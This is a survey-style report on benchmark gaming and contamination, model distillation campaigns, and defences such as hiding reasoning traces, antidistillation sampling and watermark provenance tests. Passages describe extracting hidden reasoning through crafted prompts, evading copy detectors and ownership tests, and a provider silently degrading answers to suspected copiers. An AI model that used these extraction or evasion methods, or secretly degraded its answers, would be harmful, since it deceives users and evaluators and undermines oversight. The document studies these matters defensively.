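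With 4,000 questions, a random list that scores at least half is right about 50.6% of the time on average. One such list is nearly useless, but 1,000 submissions yield about 500 of them, and the errors largely cancel in the vote. The combined list gets about 61% right. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain over guessing is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

so four times as many submissions roughly double it. The entrant has learned nothing about the subject. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 answers, and the combined list was still right only about half the time on the other 8,000.

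Their defence, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Among 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight are likely to set a new record even with no margin at all, so the attacker gets a handful of useful lists where an ordinary leaderboard gives away about 500. With a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is at most of order

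$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The Ladder also did little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own margin to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed.

An entrant with many accounts can weaken this protection because each account has its own record to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter variant that compares each entry with the scores already on the board, whoever submitted them.

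Evaluators of language models usually run the model on the hidden questions themselves, so a developer can't submit arbitrary lists of answers but can still submit many versions of a model and announce the best result. Suppose 20 equally good versions each have a 50% chance of answering any of 200 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 57% on average. In practice this gain is smaller, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can remove it completely, since some error of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ is unavoidable with $k$ submissions and $n$ questions.

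### Distillation can pass on the advantage and lose the canary

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji trained a small teacher model on GPQA Diamond, part of the GPQA science test, until it scored 95%. They then trained a student on about 20,000 medical exam questions, using the teacher's probabilities for each answer option. The student never saw a GPQA question but scored 73.9% on the test. The same kind of model trained on the medical questions without the teacher scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing among four options.

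The medical content explains little of this advantage. A student still scored 56.6% when random characters replaced the answer options, and 50% when the options were identical. The advantage also survived repeated copying. When each student trained only on its teacher's probabilities and then taught the next, the fifth student still scored 72%.

However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The student had access to the teacher's probabilities, which customers of a commercial service rarely get, and in the most successful case both models had the same tiny design. A student built on the more modern Llama 3.2 3B scored only 39.4%.

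Mansurov and colleagues later tested the more realistic case, in which the student sees only text. Four students trained on a contaminated teacher's answers to ordinary questions gained an average of 4.8 points on GPQA Diamond. When the researchers repeated the training for one of these students with an uncontaminated teacher, it gained nothing, compared with 5.1 points from the contaminated teacher.

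The test has 198 questions, so 5.1 points is ten extra correct answers. Most of the results also come from a single training run. All four students improved, which makes pure luck less likely, but three of them have no such comparison. The result suggests that some of the advantage passes through text, but doesn't reliably show how much.

A canary should pass from teacher to student much less easily. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on a million web passages, then trained a smaller student on the same passages using the teacher's probabilities. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinarily trained model of the student's size had not, and the student memorised 18 of them. Students trained on text written by the teacher memorised 2.7 times as many such passages, which is still a small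 share.

Nearly everything the student memorised was repetitive, predictable text that was easy to learn, whereas a canary is a random string and so is hard to learn. A copier's student is also less likely to memorise a canary than Borkar and colleagues' student, because it doesn't train on the teacher's original data and would see the canary only if the teacher happened to write it. Borkar and colleagues didn't test canaries, but their results make it look unlikely that a student would inherit one unless the string often appears in the teacher's answers.

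A distilled model can therefore have an inflated score without having memorized the canary. Searching its training data for test questions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the questions were only in the teacher's data. An evaluator who suspects contamination needs to identify the teacher model and examine it too.

### Marks in the wording and in the answers

A test author could have a model that watermarks its text rewrite the questions before publication, so that any model trained on the test would pick up the mark. If the test is 20,000 tokens long and the suspect model favours marked words 52% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the z-score is about 5.7. Paraphrasing the questions could remove this mark, but deleting one line, which is enough to remove a canary, would not. The author would probably also need the suspect model's weights, since most tests are too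 short for a text-only check. Like a canary, the mark would probably not pass to a distilled student, because the teacher would rarely write out the questions.

Randomly chosen answers might hold up better. The test writer creates questions with two equally correct answers and tosses a coin to decide which one counts. For instance, a question might ask for either square root of 49, with only −7 marked as right. A model that has never seen the answer key would score at most 50% on average, however capable it is. On 100 such questions, it would score 60 or more about 3% of the time, and 70 or more about once in 25,000 attempts.

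Here the evidence of a leak is the score itself, which distillation can pass on. If a student inherited a five-point advantage, an author would need about 1,000 questions to detect it at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. However, such questions are harder to write, and honest models get lower scores on them. A developer who notices the pattern could also train the model to choose between the answers at random.

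### New questions and private copies

*Excess Separability* recommends that authors set aside a random part of every test when they create it. The random split makes the two parts equally difficult on average, so a model that does much better on the published part than on the reserved part has probably seen the published questions. With 500 questions in each part and a score of around 80%, chance alone produces differences of up to about 5 points, so this method detects only substantial leaks.

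Creating a matching set of questions later takes more work. GSM1k, for example, required writing new questions to match the school mathematics test GSM8K. Probing a model's internal activity is not yet a good substitute. *Excess Separability* cites a probe that was barely better than chance at recognising text that had appeared in training once or twice.

Another option is to keep generating new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess missing parts of test questions. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing tests. They still guessed some of the missing parts, possibly because the new questions followed recognisable patterns.

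Such patterns weaken any scheme that rewrites or regularly replaces old questions. Changing the names and numbers defeats a model that memorised the answers, but not one that has trained on the template thousands of times. Angulo and colleagues suggest choosing the changes before the test and reporting scores on both the original and altered questions. Replacing questions also makes progress harder to measure, because a new set may be easier or harder than the last. Reusing some old questions for comparison would help, but these are the most likely to have leaked.

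Confidential testing is meant to keep test questions out of the provider's logs. A double-blind evaluation, like the one Isaac, Messing and Lum piloted, aims to run the test without showing the developer the questions or giving the evaluator the model. But the test still reveals a score, so a developer who can repeat it often enough can select model versions that score well. It also can't help with a question whose source is already in the training data.

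Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from correcting them. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji point to MMLU, in which later researchers found numerous errors that would have been harder to find in a private test.

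## What can a provider do while its model is being copied?

A provider can make copying slower and more expensive, mainly by hiding the model's reasoning traces and shutting down groups of accounts that work together. It can't stop copying completely while it sells the model's answers to the public. It can also tamper with the answers it sends to suspected copiers. US agencies recommend this, but they report that copiers check for it. Some honest customers would also get the altered answers.

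### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges with Claude, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, scoring answers against a rubric to guide another model's training.

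In September, Anthropic reported on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including distillation. One distillation case was the only misuse in the report that involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The rest involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

OpenAI announced a case of its own on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected.

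The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in the same month accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from US models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

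Other accusations came earlier. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. ASIS International reported that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote of coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. That warning responds to possible sanctions and does not address the specific allegations. Johnson asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's claim but had received no reply by publication.

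Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the three laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from other companies that had seen the same actors. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. These are sensible kinds of evidence, but the records are private. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding details for security reasons.

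Some dates in the agencies' advisory also conflict with the models' release dates. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI makes freely available.

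None of this makes it likely that the campaigns were invented. Several companies have described the same pattern, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others had an obvious motive. But the accusers have motives too, so their totals are best read as one side's estimates. Anthropic presents its findings as a reason to keep export controls on advanced chips, and OpenAI has asked Congress to tighten them, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

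### Spotting the copier

Early detectors measured the spacing between queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) was designed for image classifiers. For every picture a customer sends, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that got the same label. An honest customer's photographs might give distances of 8, 11, 9, 10 and 12, which roughly follow a bell curve. Copiers at that time often made new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount, which might give 10, 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2. PRADA raises an alarm when a customer's distances stop looking like a bell curve. In its tests, it caught every extraction attack known at the time and raised no false alarms.

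The detector relied on the spacing between the artificial images that copiers sent. Real photographs, which Orekondy and colleagues used in *Knockoff Nets*, don't leave this spacing, and spreading the queries over many accounts leaves only a short record of each for the detector to examine. Customers of language models routinely send ordinary sentences, which are the equivalent of real photographs, and spread their requests over many accounts.

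Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The request is ordinary on its own and became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also looks for shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company.

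Usage per account is a weak signal by itself. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February case came from about 24,000 accounts, fewer than 700 each on average. In OpenAI's case, the 4,000 users seen on 24 and 25 July had sent an average of four suspicious prompts each. Any usage limit low enough to stop them would have been too strict for ordinary customers. They were detected because all the prompts followed a similar pattern.

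Once a provider has found one account, it can look for others connected to it. OpenAI says it now bans whole networks, thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, some less than two hours after an attack began. But Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. It also notes that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated requests. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much data the bans kept from the copiers.

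Sharing information between companies should help more, because the agencies describe copiers who automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. A provider that sees only its own traffic may think it has stopped the copying when the copier has switched routes.

Some copying leaves the provider nothing to detect. Martindale describes buying third-party conversations as a route that is hard to close. If a reseller keeps its customers' chats and sells them, the provider would see normal traffic, because the prompts came from real users with real questions.

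### Withholding the reasoning

Since a provider can't reliably tell copiers from customers, it may do better to withhold from everyone the text that is most useful for training a student model, which is usually the reasoning trace.

*DistillGuard* (2026) compared defences that act on a model's output and found most of them weak, but removing the reasoning from the output was an exception. A student model trained with the reasoning scored 67.8% on a mathematics test, while one trained without it scored 31.4%.

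Commercial services usually show a summary of the reasoning, which protects less. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the results of Anthropic's own comparison. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%.

The test has 500 problems, so the difference is 43 problems, too many to be luck. How much protection the summaries gave depends on the student's score before training. If it started at 50%, the summaries produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement that the full traces did, but if it started at 70%, they produced only about a sixth. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on this test, partly because leading models could reproduce some of its solutions. Leaked solutions could inflate both scores, though they don't easily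 explain the gap.

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI describes a similar comparison it ran on cybersecurity tasks. It trained two student models from the same base model, one on exact traces and the other on the summaries and final answers that users see. The student trained on exact traces generally scored higher. OpenAI treats distillation as a safety matter as well as a commercial one, because a copy may gain offensive skills and lose the safeguards.

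Users can sometimes recover a reasoning trace that a provider has hidden. In OpenAI's July case, operators recovered protected reasoning through crafted interactions with the model, using a bug that OpenAI has since fixed. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and the company says other developers' models have it too.

Anthropic described its measures in October. For two of its newest models, API accounts created after 31 August can't edit earlier parts of a conversation, which was one way to extract the models' reasoning. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests.

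Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says these methods cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, but calls the evidence early. The company statement quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) refers specifically to reasoning tokens, which are now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Copiers can still collect final answers and summaries.

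Anthropic also can't count copiers it hasn't noticed. Suppose known copiers used to take 100 units of reasoning and now take 5, while others use a new method to take 20 undetected. Anthropic would report a 95% cut when the true cut was 75%.

Even a real cut of 99% may leave a large campaign with plenty of data, since 1% of 16 million exchanges is 160,000. In Meta's watermark experiments, about 2,000 traces were enough to raise a small student model's score on school mathematics by more than ten points. A laboratory training a leading model needs far more material than that, and harder material, so the cut would probably hinder it. The effect would be much smaller if the copier kept the best of the exchanges that still got through.

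The same caution applies to OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that attacks aimed at reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement is large, but OpenAI measured it on an internal benchmark in which six AI models play the attacker, so it covers only the kinds of attack those models came up with. If outside attackers did as well as those models, a million attempts would still produce 2,000 successes. At that volume, the bans and charges for failed attempts may matter more than the remaining leaks.

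### What honest customers pay

Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000. A service with 10 million ordinary requests a day could still wrongly block almost 10,000 of its customers' requests daily. Some developers also have to rewrite software that relied on editing a conversation.

Anthropic has also given up revenue, by its own account turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The figure in the agencies' advisory is in the billions, but the agencies were estimating what copiers obtained, while Anthropic was counting what it refused. 许 reports Anthropic's remark that distillers are paying customers, so doing nothing is the easier choice for any provider. Anthropic wants its competitors to adopt similar defences, because otherwise copiers will move to whichever model is easiest to copy. This is probably right, though it also suits Anthropic, which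 has already paid for its own defences.

O'Shei objects to providers hiding a model's reasoning. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and when an AI agent works alone for hours, its reasoning often shows the first sign that it has gone wrong. A customer who can't read it may not find out until the agent deletes something. Summaries help, but the provider decides what to leave out of them.

A provider could show full traces to customers whose identity it has verified. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used these routes most often. These groups include many of the people with the best reasons to read a model's reasoning, so they could face stricter checks and still see less of it.

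### Making the text bad to learn from

A provider can also let the copier take the text but make it less useful for training. HoneypotNet does something similar by poisoning the probabilities that an image classifier returns. If customers receive only text, the provider has to poison the text itself.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) chooses the teacher's words for this purpose. The provider can't see the copier's student, so it uses a proxy with weights $\theta$, as Xu and colleagues' fingerprint does. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the proxy's error on a set of problems. Training the proxy on a token $v$ moves its weights a small step in the direction $\nabla \log p_\theta(v)$, and this changes its error by an amount proportional to

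$$\Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(v)$$

A positive value means that learning the token makes the proxy worse at the problems. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

$$p_T(v)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random its writing is, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it favours harmful tokens.

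Calculating $\Delta$ separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead make a second copy of the proxy and move its weights slightly in the direction that increases its error:

$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell}(v) - \log p_\theta(v)}{\varepsilon}$$

The teacher gives more weight to words that a slightly worse student would be more likely to produce. This requires two extra runs of a small model for each token.

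An invented example shows the catch. A teacher is about to write the result of a sum whose correct answer is 12. The token "12" has $\Delta = -0.5$, "twelve" has 1, and the wrong answer "14" has 3. With the temperature at 1, the probabilities come out as follows:

| Next token | Ordinary | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| twelve | 39% | 56% | 40% |
| 14 | 1% | 4% | 57% |

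A small push mostly replaces one correct token with another that is less useful for training the student. A large push makes the teacher give the wrong answer more than half the time. The provider has to decide how much of the teacher's accuracy to sacrifice to make the student worse.

Savani and colleagues compared their method with raising the sampling temperature, which also makes a teacher's text worse. At the same teacher accuracy, their method harmed the student much more. But a provider using it would have to either give all its customers slightly worse answers or identify the copiers and use it only on them.

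Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, try to avoid the loss of accuracy by rewriting the teacher's traces. The teacher can still solve the problem as well as before, but the customer gets an altered account of its reasoning. The rewriting can make the trace harder to learn from or put a watermark in it. This suits a provider that publishes its model's reasoning. A provider that already withholds the traces can alter only summaries and answers, and it can't change an answer much without making it worse.

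Copiers can also discard some of the bad material. They can use programs to check answers to mathematics and coding problems and remove the obviously wrong ones before training the student. Antidistillation text that reaches the right answer would pass that check. But none of these methods is meant for a copier who wants Claude to grade answers, as DeepSeek allegedly did.

### Should a provider secretly alter its answers?

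The agencies advise US companies to subtly change the responses they give suspected distillers, to make the copying less useful. In the same advisory, they say the Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect defensive countermeasures.

Whether the advice can work depends on how subtle the change is. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and the provider lowers this to 75% for suspected copiers. A copier could usually detect the difference by asking each version about 1,100 questions. If the provider lowers it only to 79.5%, the copier would need about 100,000 questions per version, which is still a small part of a campaign with millions of exchanges. A drop of half a point would also hardly harm the copy. Methods like antidistillation sampling are harder to notice because they can make the text worse for training while keeping accuracy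 almost the same. To detect them, a copier would have to train a small student on part of the data, which companies that train models for a living can do.

The advice makes more sense as a way to waste a copier's time. If any batch of answers might be spoiled, the copier has to test every batch and may throw away good data. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this slows a real copying campaign.

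The stronger objection to giving suspected copiers altered answers is that some honest customers would get them too. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts would flag 900 copiers and 999 honest customers. More than half of the people receiving altered answers would have done nothing wrong. A customer whose request is blocked knows it and can complain, but one who gets a subtly worse medical summary or piece of code may not realize anything is wrong.

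People who evaluate models would be especially likely to be mistaken for attackers, because they send many similar questions about one narrow skill, which is close to Anthropic's description of a distillation attack. If the provider then weakened its answers without telling them, they would underestimate the model and might miss dangerous abilities.

Anthropic seems to have tried this and backed down. *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026), an item on the obscure news site AI Brief, reports that the company apologised for silently degrading Claude Fable 5's answers when it suspected distillation. Researchers and competitors had complained that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. Anthropic reportedly agreed to send such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and to tell the user. If the account is accurate, the agencies'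 September recommendation was for a practice that a leading provider had already dropped in response to complaints.

If a provider openly switches copiers to a weaker model, they learn that they have been noticed and can move to another account. They also still get the weaker model's answers. But the switch limits what they can take from the better model, and the provider doesn't have to deceive anyone. An honest customer who gets switched will also know about it and can respond.

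### Planting decoys in the hidden reasoning

A provider could alter its model's answers to identify the copier, without trying to harm the student model. But planting an invented fact, for example, has the same drawback as giving spoiled answers, because some of the suspected accounts will belong to honest people who might believe it.

Withheld reasoning looks like a better place for a mark, because the mark can appear often without honest customers seeing it. A provider could give the reasoning a distinctive style or a separate text watermark, then test suspect models for that mark. A student model with the mark would probably have learned it from reasoning that the provider never sold, which is more incriminating than a mark that anyone could pick up from published answers.

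The watermark would have to be in the reasoning from the start. When someone gets a model to copy out its hidden trace, the service may also apply its ordinary watermark to the visible copy, but copying leaves the model almost no choice of words, so that watermark can change very little of the text. A watermark already in the trace would survive exact copying, but it would survive less well if the model translated or summarised the trace. 许 reports that Anthropic has already blocked attempts to get Claude's reasoning in another language.

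## How strong is the evidence when a suspect model shows the hidden mark?

A well-run test can practically rule out coincidence, but it can't show how the mark got into the suspect model. A dishonest accuser can also build triggers that make independent models look like copies. A suspect model that shows no mark may still be a copy.

### Ruling out coincidence

The owner starts by assuming that the suspect model has no connection to the secret (the null hypothesis), then calculates the p-value, the chance that an unrelated model would score at least as high as the suspect. The owner accuses the suspect only if the p-value is below a threshold chosen before testing, such as 1 in 1,000. This threshold is the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated models that the owner would wrongly accuse.

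Suppose the owner sends 100 triggers. An unrelated model gives the planted response to 10 of them by chance, and the suspect gives it to 38. If each trigger has an independent 10% chance of working on an unrelated model, the p-value is

$$\sum_{k=38}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{100-k}\approx 10^{-13}$$

or about one in 10 trillion.

That p-value depends heavily on the 10% match rate, and a single unrelated model is weak evidence for that rate. If unrelated models trained on data like the suspect's matched 20% of the time, the p-value would be about 1 in 40,000. At 30% it would be about 5%. The calculation also assumes that the triggers are independent. If they were ten versions each of ten pictures, a model might match all the versions of a picture or none, so 38 matches would amount to about four pictures out of ten. At a 10% match rate, an unrelated model would match four or more pictures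 1.3% of the time.

With a text watermark, the owner can calculate the false-positive rate without testing other models, because the key is random. For the Gumbel-max scheme, Sander and colleagues give the exact distribution of the detector's score for unmarked text, from which the owner can calculate this rate.

The owner must also fix the secret before the test, because the p-value is invalid if someone picks the triggers after seeing the suspect's answers. A dated cryptographic commitment, as in Adi and colleagues' scheme, prevents this.

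### Testing many suspects with many keys

An unrelated model with a 10% hit rate gets 20 or more hits about once in 500 tests. An owner who tries ten trigger sets on each of 20 models runs 200 tests. If the tests are independent and all the models are unrelated, there is a 33% chance that at least one model reaches 20 hits. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000, the owner has to divide that rate by all 200 tests, including those that found nothing, which raises the number of hits required from 21 to 26. The suspect with 38 hits is still well above this.

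Testing many suspects can take little computing, but it raises the chance of a false match. Chang and colleagues needed about 450 hours on a single graphics processor to prepare their text-only watermark test, but only about 1.6 hours to test each suspect. The test ranks the real key among 999 decoys, so its lowest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000. An owner who tested 100 innocent models would have about a 10% chance of seeing the real key rank first for at least one of them.

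The false-positive rate also varies between keys. Chang and colleagues tested each of their 1,000 keys on text from 43 unrelated models, using a threshold meant to flag 5% of samples. The median key flagged 4.3%, but the worst flagged 23% to 26%, depending on the watermark's window. Chance explains some of this spread, since even if every key were perfectly calibrated, the worst could flag about 13.5%. An owner should still test a key on unrelated models before using it.

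### Triggers that incriminate innocent models

A dated commitment proves only that the triggers existed before the dispute. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an accuser can prepare triggers that will incriminate models nobody has built yet.

Their attack uses adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. An image that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. The accuser trains several models on data similar to what competitors will use, alters 100 images until those models give the same wrong labels, and registers the images and labels with a date. A model that a competitor later releases is likely to give many of those labels too.

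Liu and colleagues compared the resulting scores with three possible thresholds for proof: the highest score among unrelated models, the lowest among genuine copies, and a midpoint. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, where the innocent model differed from the accuser's in both design and training images.

| Scheme | Highest unrelated model | Midpoint | Lowest genuine copy | Innocent model, false claim |
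|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues' backdoor | 10% | 29% | 48% | 94% |
| Entangled watermark | 2% | 33% | 64% | 69% |
| DAWN | 1% | 39% | 76% | 69% |

The choice of threshold also affects honest claims. Under Adi and colleagues' scheme, the suspect with 38 hits would count as copied under the first two thresholds but not the third.

The attack also worked on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, although Liu and colleagues didn't know its design or training data. The service gave the planned wrong label to 68% of the altered photographs, which is above the strictest threshold for Adi and colleagues' scheme on that task (59%). *FIT-Print* (2025) reports a similar weakness in three fingerprinting methods. After the attack, independent models looked roughly as similar to the accuser's model as genuine copies did, or more so.

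Liu and colleagues assume dated commitments from the start, so their remedies go further:

- A judge trains some unrelated models and rejects any trigger set that incriminates them. The judge must limit how often people can file claims, or an accuser could learn to get around those models.
- The judge chooses the triggers. Owners who plant a watermark then have to involve the judge for every model they release, even if no dispute ever arises.
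- Developers train their models to resist adversarial examples. In one test this cut the matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long, and 32.5% is still above the midpoint for Adi and colleagues' scheme.

The first remedy seems the most practical for language models, because the judge could use the many unrelated models that already exist. Using them would also expose an accuser who had registered questions that most models get wrong in the same way.

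### Innocent ways to acquire a mark

Even if the mark is genuine and the test is fair, the result shows only that the suspect model learned from marked text. The suspect's developer may have collected that text from public web pages, bought it from a reseller, or distilled a third company's model that was itself a copy. Someone could also forge the mark, as in DITTO, and publish the forged text where that developer was likely to collect it.

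A very sensitive test makes innocent explanations more plausible. Sander and colleagues' 2024 test could detect a mark when only 1% of the training data carried it, and a popular model's writing could plausibly make up that share of some web collections. Chang and colleagues' text-only test needs a much larger share, so a positive result from it suggests heavier use of marked text. But both results come from small fine-tuning sets and may not hold for a model trained on trillions of words.

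A student model doesn't seem to test positive just because it generally resembles its teacher. Chang and colleagues also trained 50 students on unmarked traces from the same teacher, and their test flagged none of them.

### What a negative result leaves open

A suspect that shows no mark may be a copy that never inherited it, or one in which later training has hidden it. Chang and colleagues report that rewriting the teacher's traces before training also hides the mark from text-only tests, though it can still be found in the weights. Moderate compression reduced detection by at most three percentage points, while heavier compression made the students much worse at mathematics. After further reinforcement learning, the test still detected every student at a 5% false-positive rate.

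The suspect's owner can also interfere with the test. Random strings are easy to recognise, so a filter could block them or send them to another model. Ordinary questions are harder to filter, and Chang and colleagues use 1,900 mathematics problems. But that many questions about one skill look much like a distillation attack, so the suspect's defences might block the tester's account.

Blending several models weakens the result too. If the service sends a random quarter of its queries to the copy that scored 38 and the rest to an unrelated model that scores 10, the expected score is 17 out of 100, which an unrelated model would reach about 2% of the time. An owner with 1,000 triggers could expect 170 hits, which an unrelated model would reach less than once in a billion tests. More triggers wouldn't help if the service sent each query to three models and returned the most common answer, because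 the two unrelated models would usually outvote the copy. Voting triples the service's computing costs, though, and suits labels and short answers better than long text.

### Tests that need nothing planted

Training itself leaves traces that an owner can look for in a copy, even if the original model had no watermark. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) tests for these traces using the owner's private training data. A classifier places examples it trained on at a different distance from the boundaries between classes than new examples, and its copies inherit some of this difference. The method identified copies with over 99% confidence from as few as 50 private examples. One version requires access to the suspect model's weights, while another needs only the labels it outputs.

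A test for copying can also flag models that learned independently from similar data. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an unrelated model scored as high as 90 on a 100-point scale of evidence for copying, while one genuine copy scored only 73.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena send short random prompts to two language models and count how often both continue with the same token. They conclude that the suspect derives from the supposed parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any of several unrelated models. This works for fine-tuned versions of a model, which usually stay close to the original, but a distilled student that started from a different base model may agree much less. *Stemma* (2026) also looks for related models and needs only text from the suspect, plus token probabilities from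 the original. Neither paper deals with a suspect's owner who tries to evade the test.

Other tests try to identify the teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) compares patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. It scored well above the 20% expected by chance but left considerable room for improvement. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses sentence patterns and needs only text. Its method can decline to name a teacher, and it consistently identified the source of publicly released models that had gone through further training.

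Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, need more access: the suspect's token probabilities and an earlier version of the same model. They score each candidate teacher's text $y$ by

$$\ell_{\text{earlier}}(y)-\ell_{\text{suspect}}(y)$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly a model predicts the text, averaged over its tokens. If the earlier version scores 1.2 on one teacher's text and the suspect scores 0.9, the improvement is 0.3. If another teacher's text improves by only 0.05, the first is the likelier source.

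The method picked the right teacher from a list of candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained and for seven public models. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder. Their test detected 13 of the 19 students. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the test gave no false positives as long as they had set the threshold using other students of that teacher. With an unfamiliar teacher, it gave five false positives out of 19. The method also depends on having the teacher's reasoning traces, which a provider has for its own model but an outside auditor often won't. With only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it never identified R1 correctly.

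This kind of test can also mislead when two models learned from the same teacher. When Rawat and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it ranked DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers. But R1 showed signs of having learned from OpenAI's o1, so GPT-OSS may resemble R1 because both learned from o1. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS and call the result highly uncertain.

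In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) train two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. So far they have tested one pair of model designs.

| Test | Access to the suspect | Copies detected | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Text | 80–90% of derived models | 5–10% of accusations |
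| Rawat and colleagues | Probabilities and an earlier version | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 with an unfamiliar teacher |
| Chen and Du | Probabilities | All | Threshold set at 2% |
| Chang and colleagues, planted watermark | Text | 45–79%, depending on the window | Threshold set at 0.1% |

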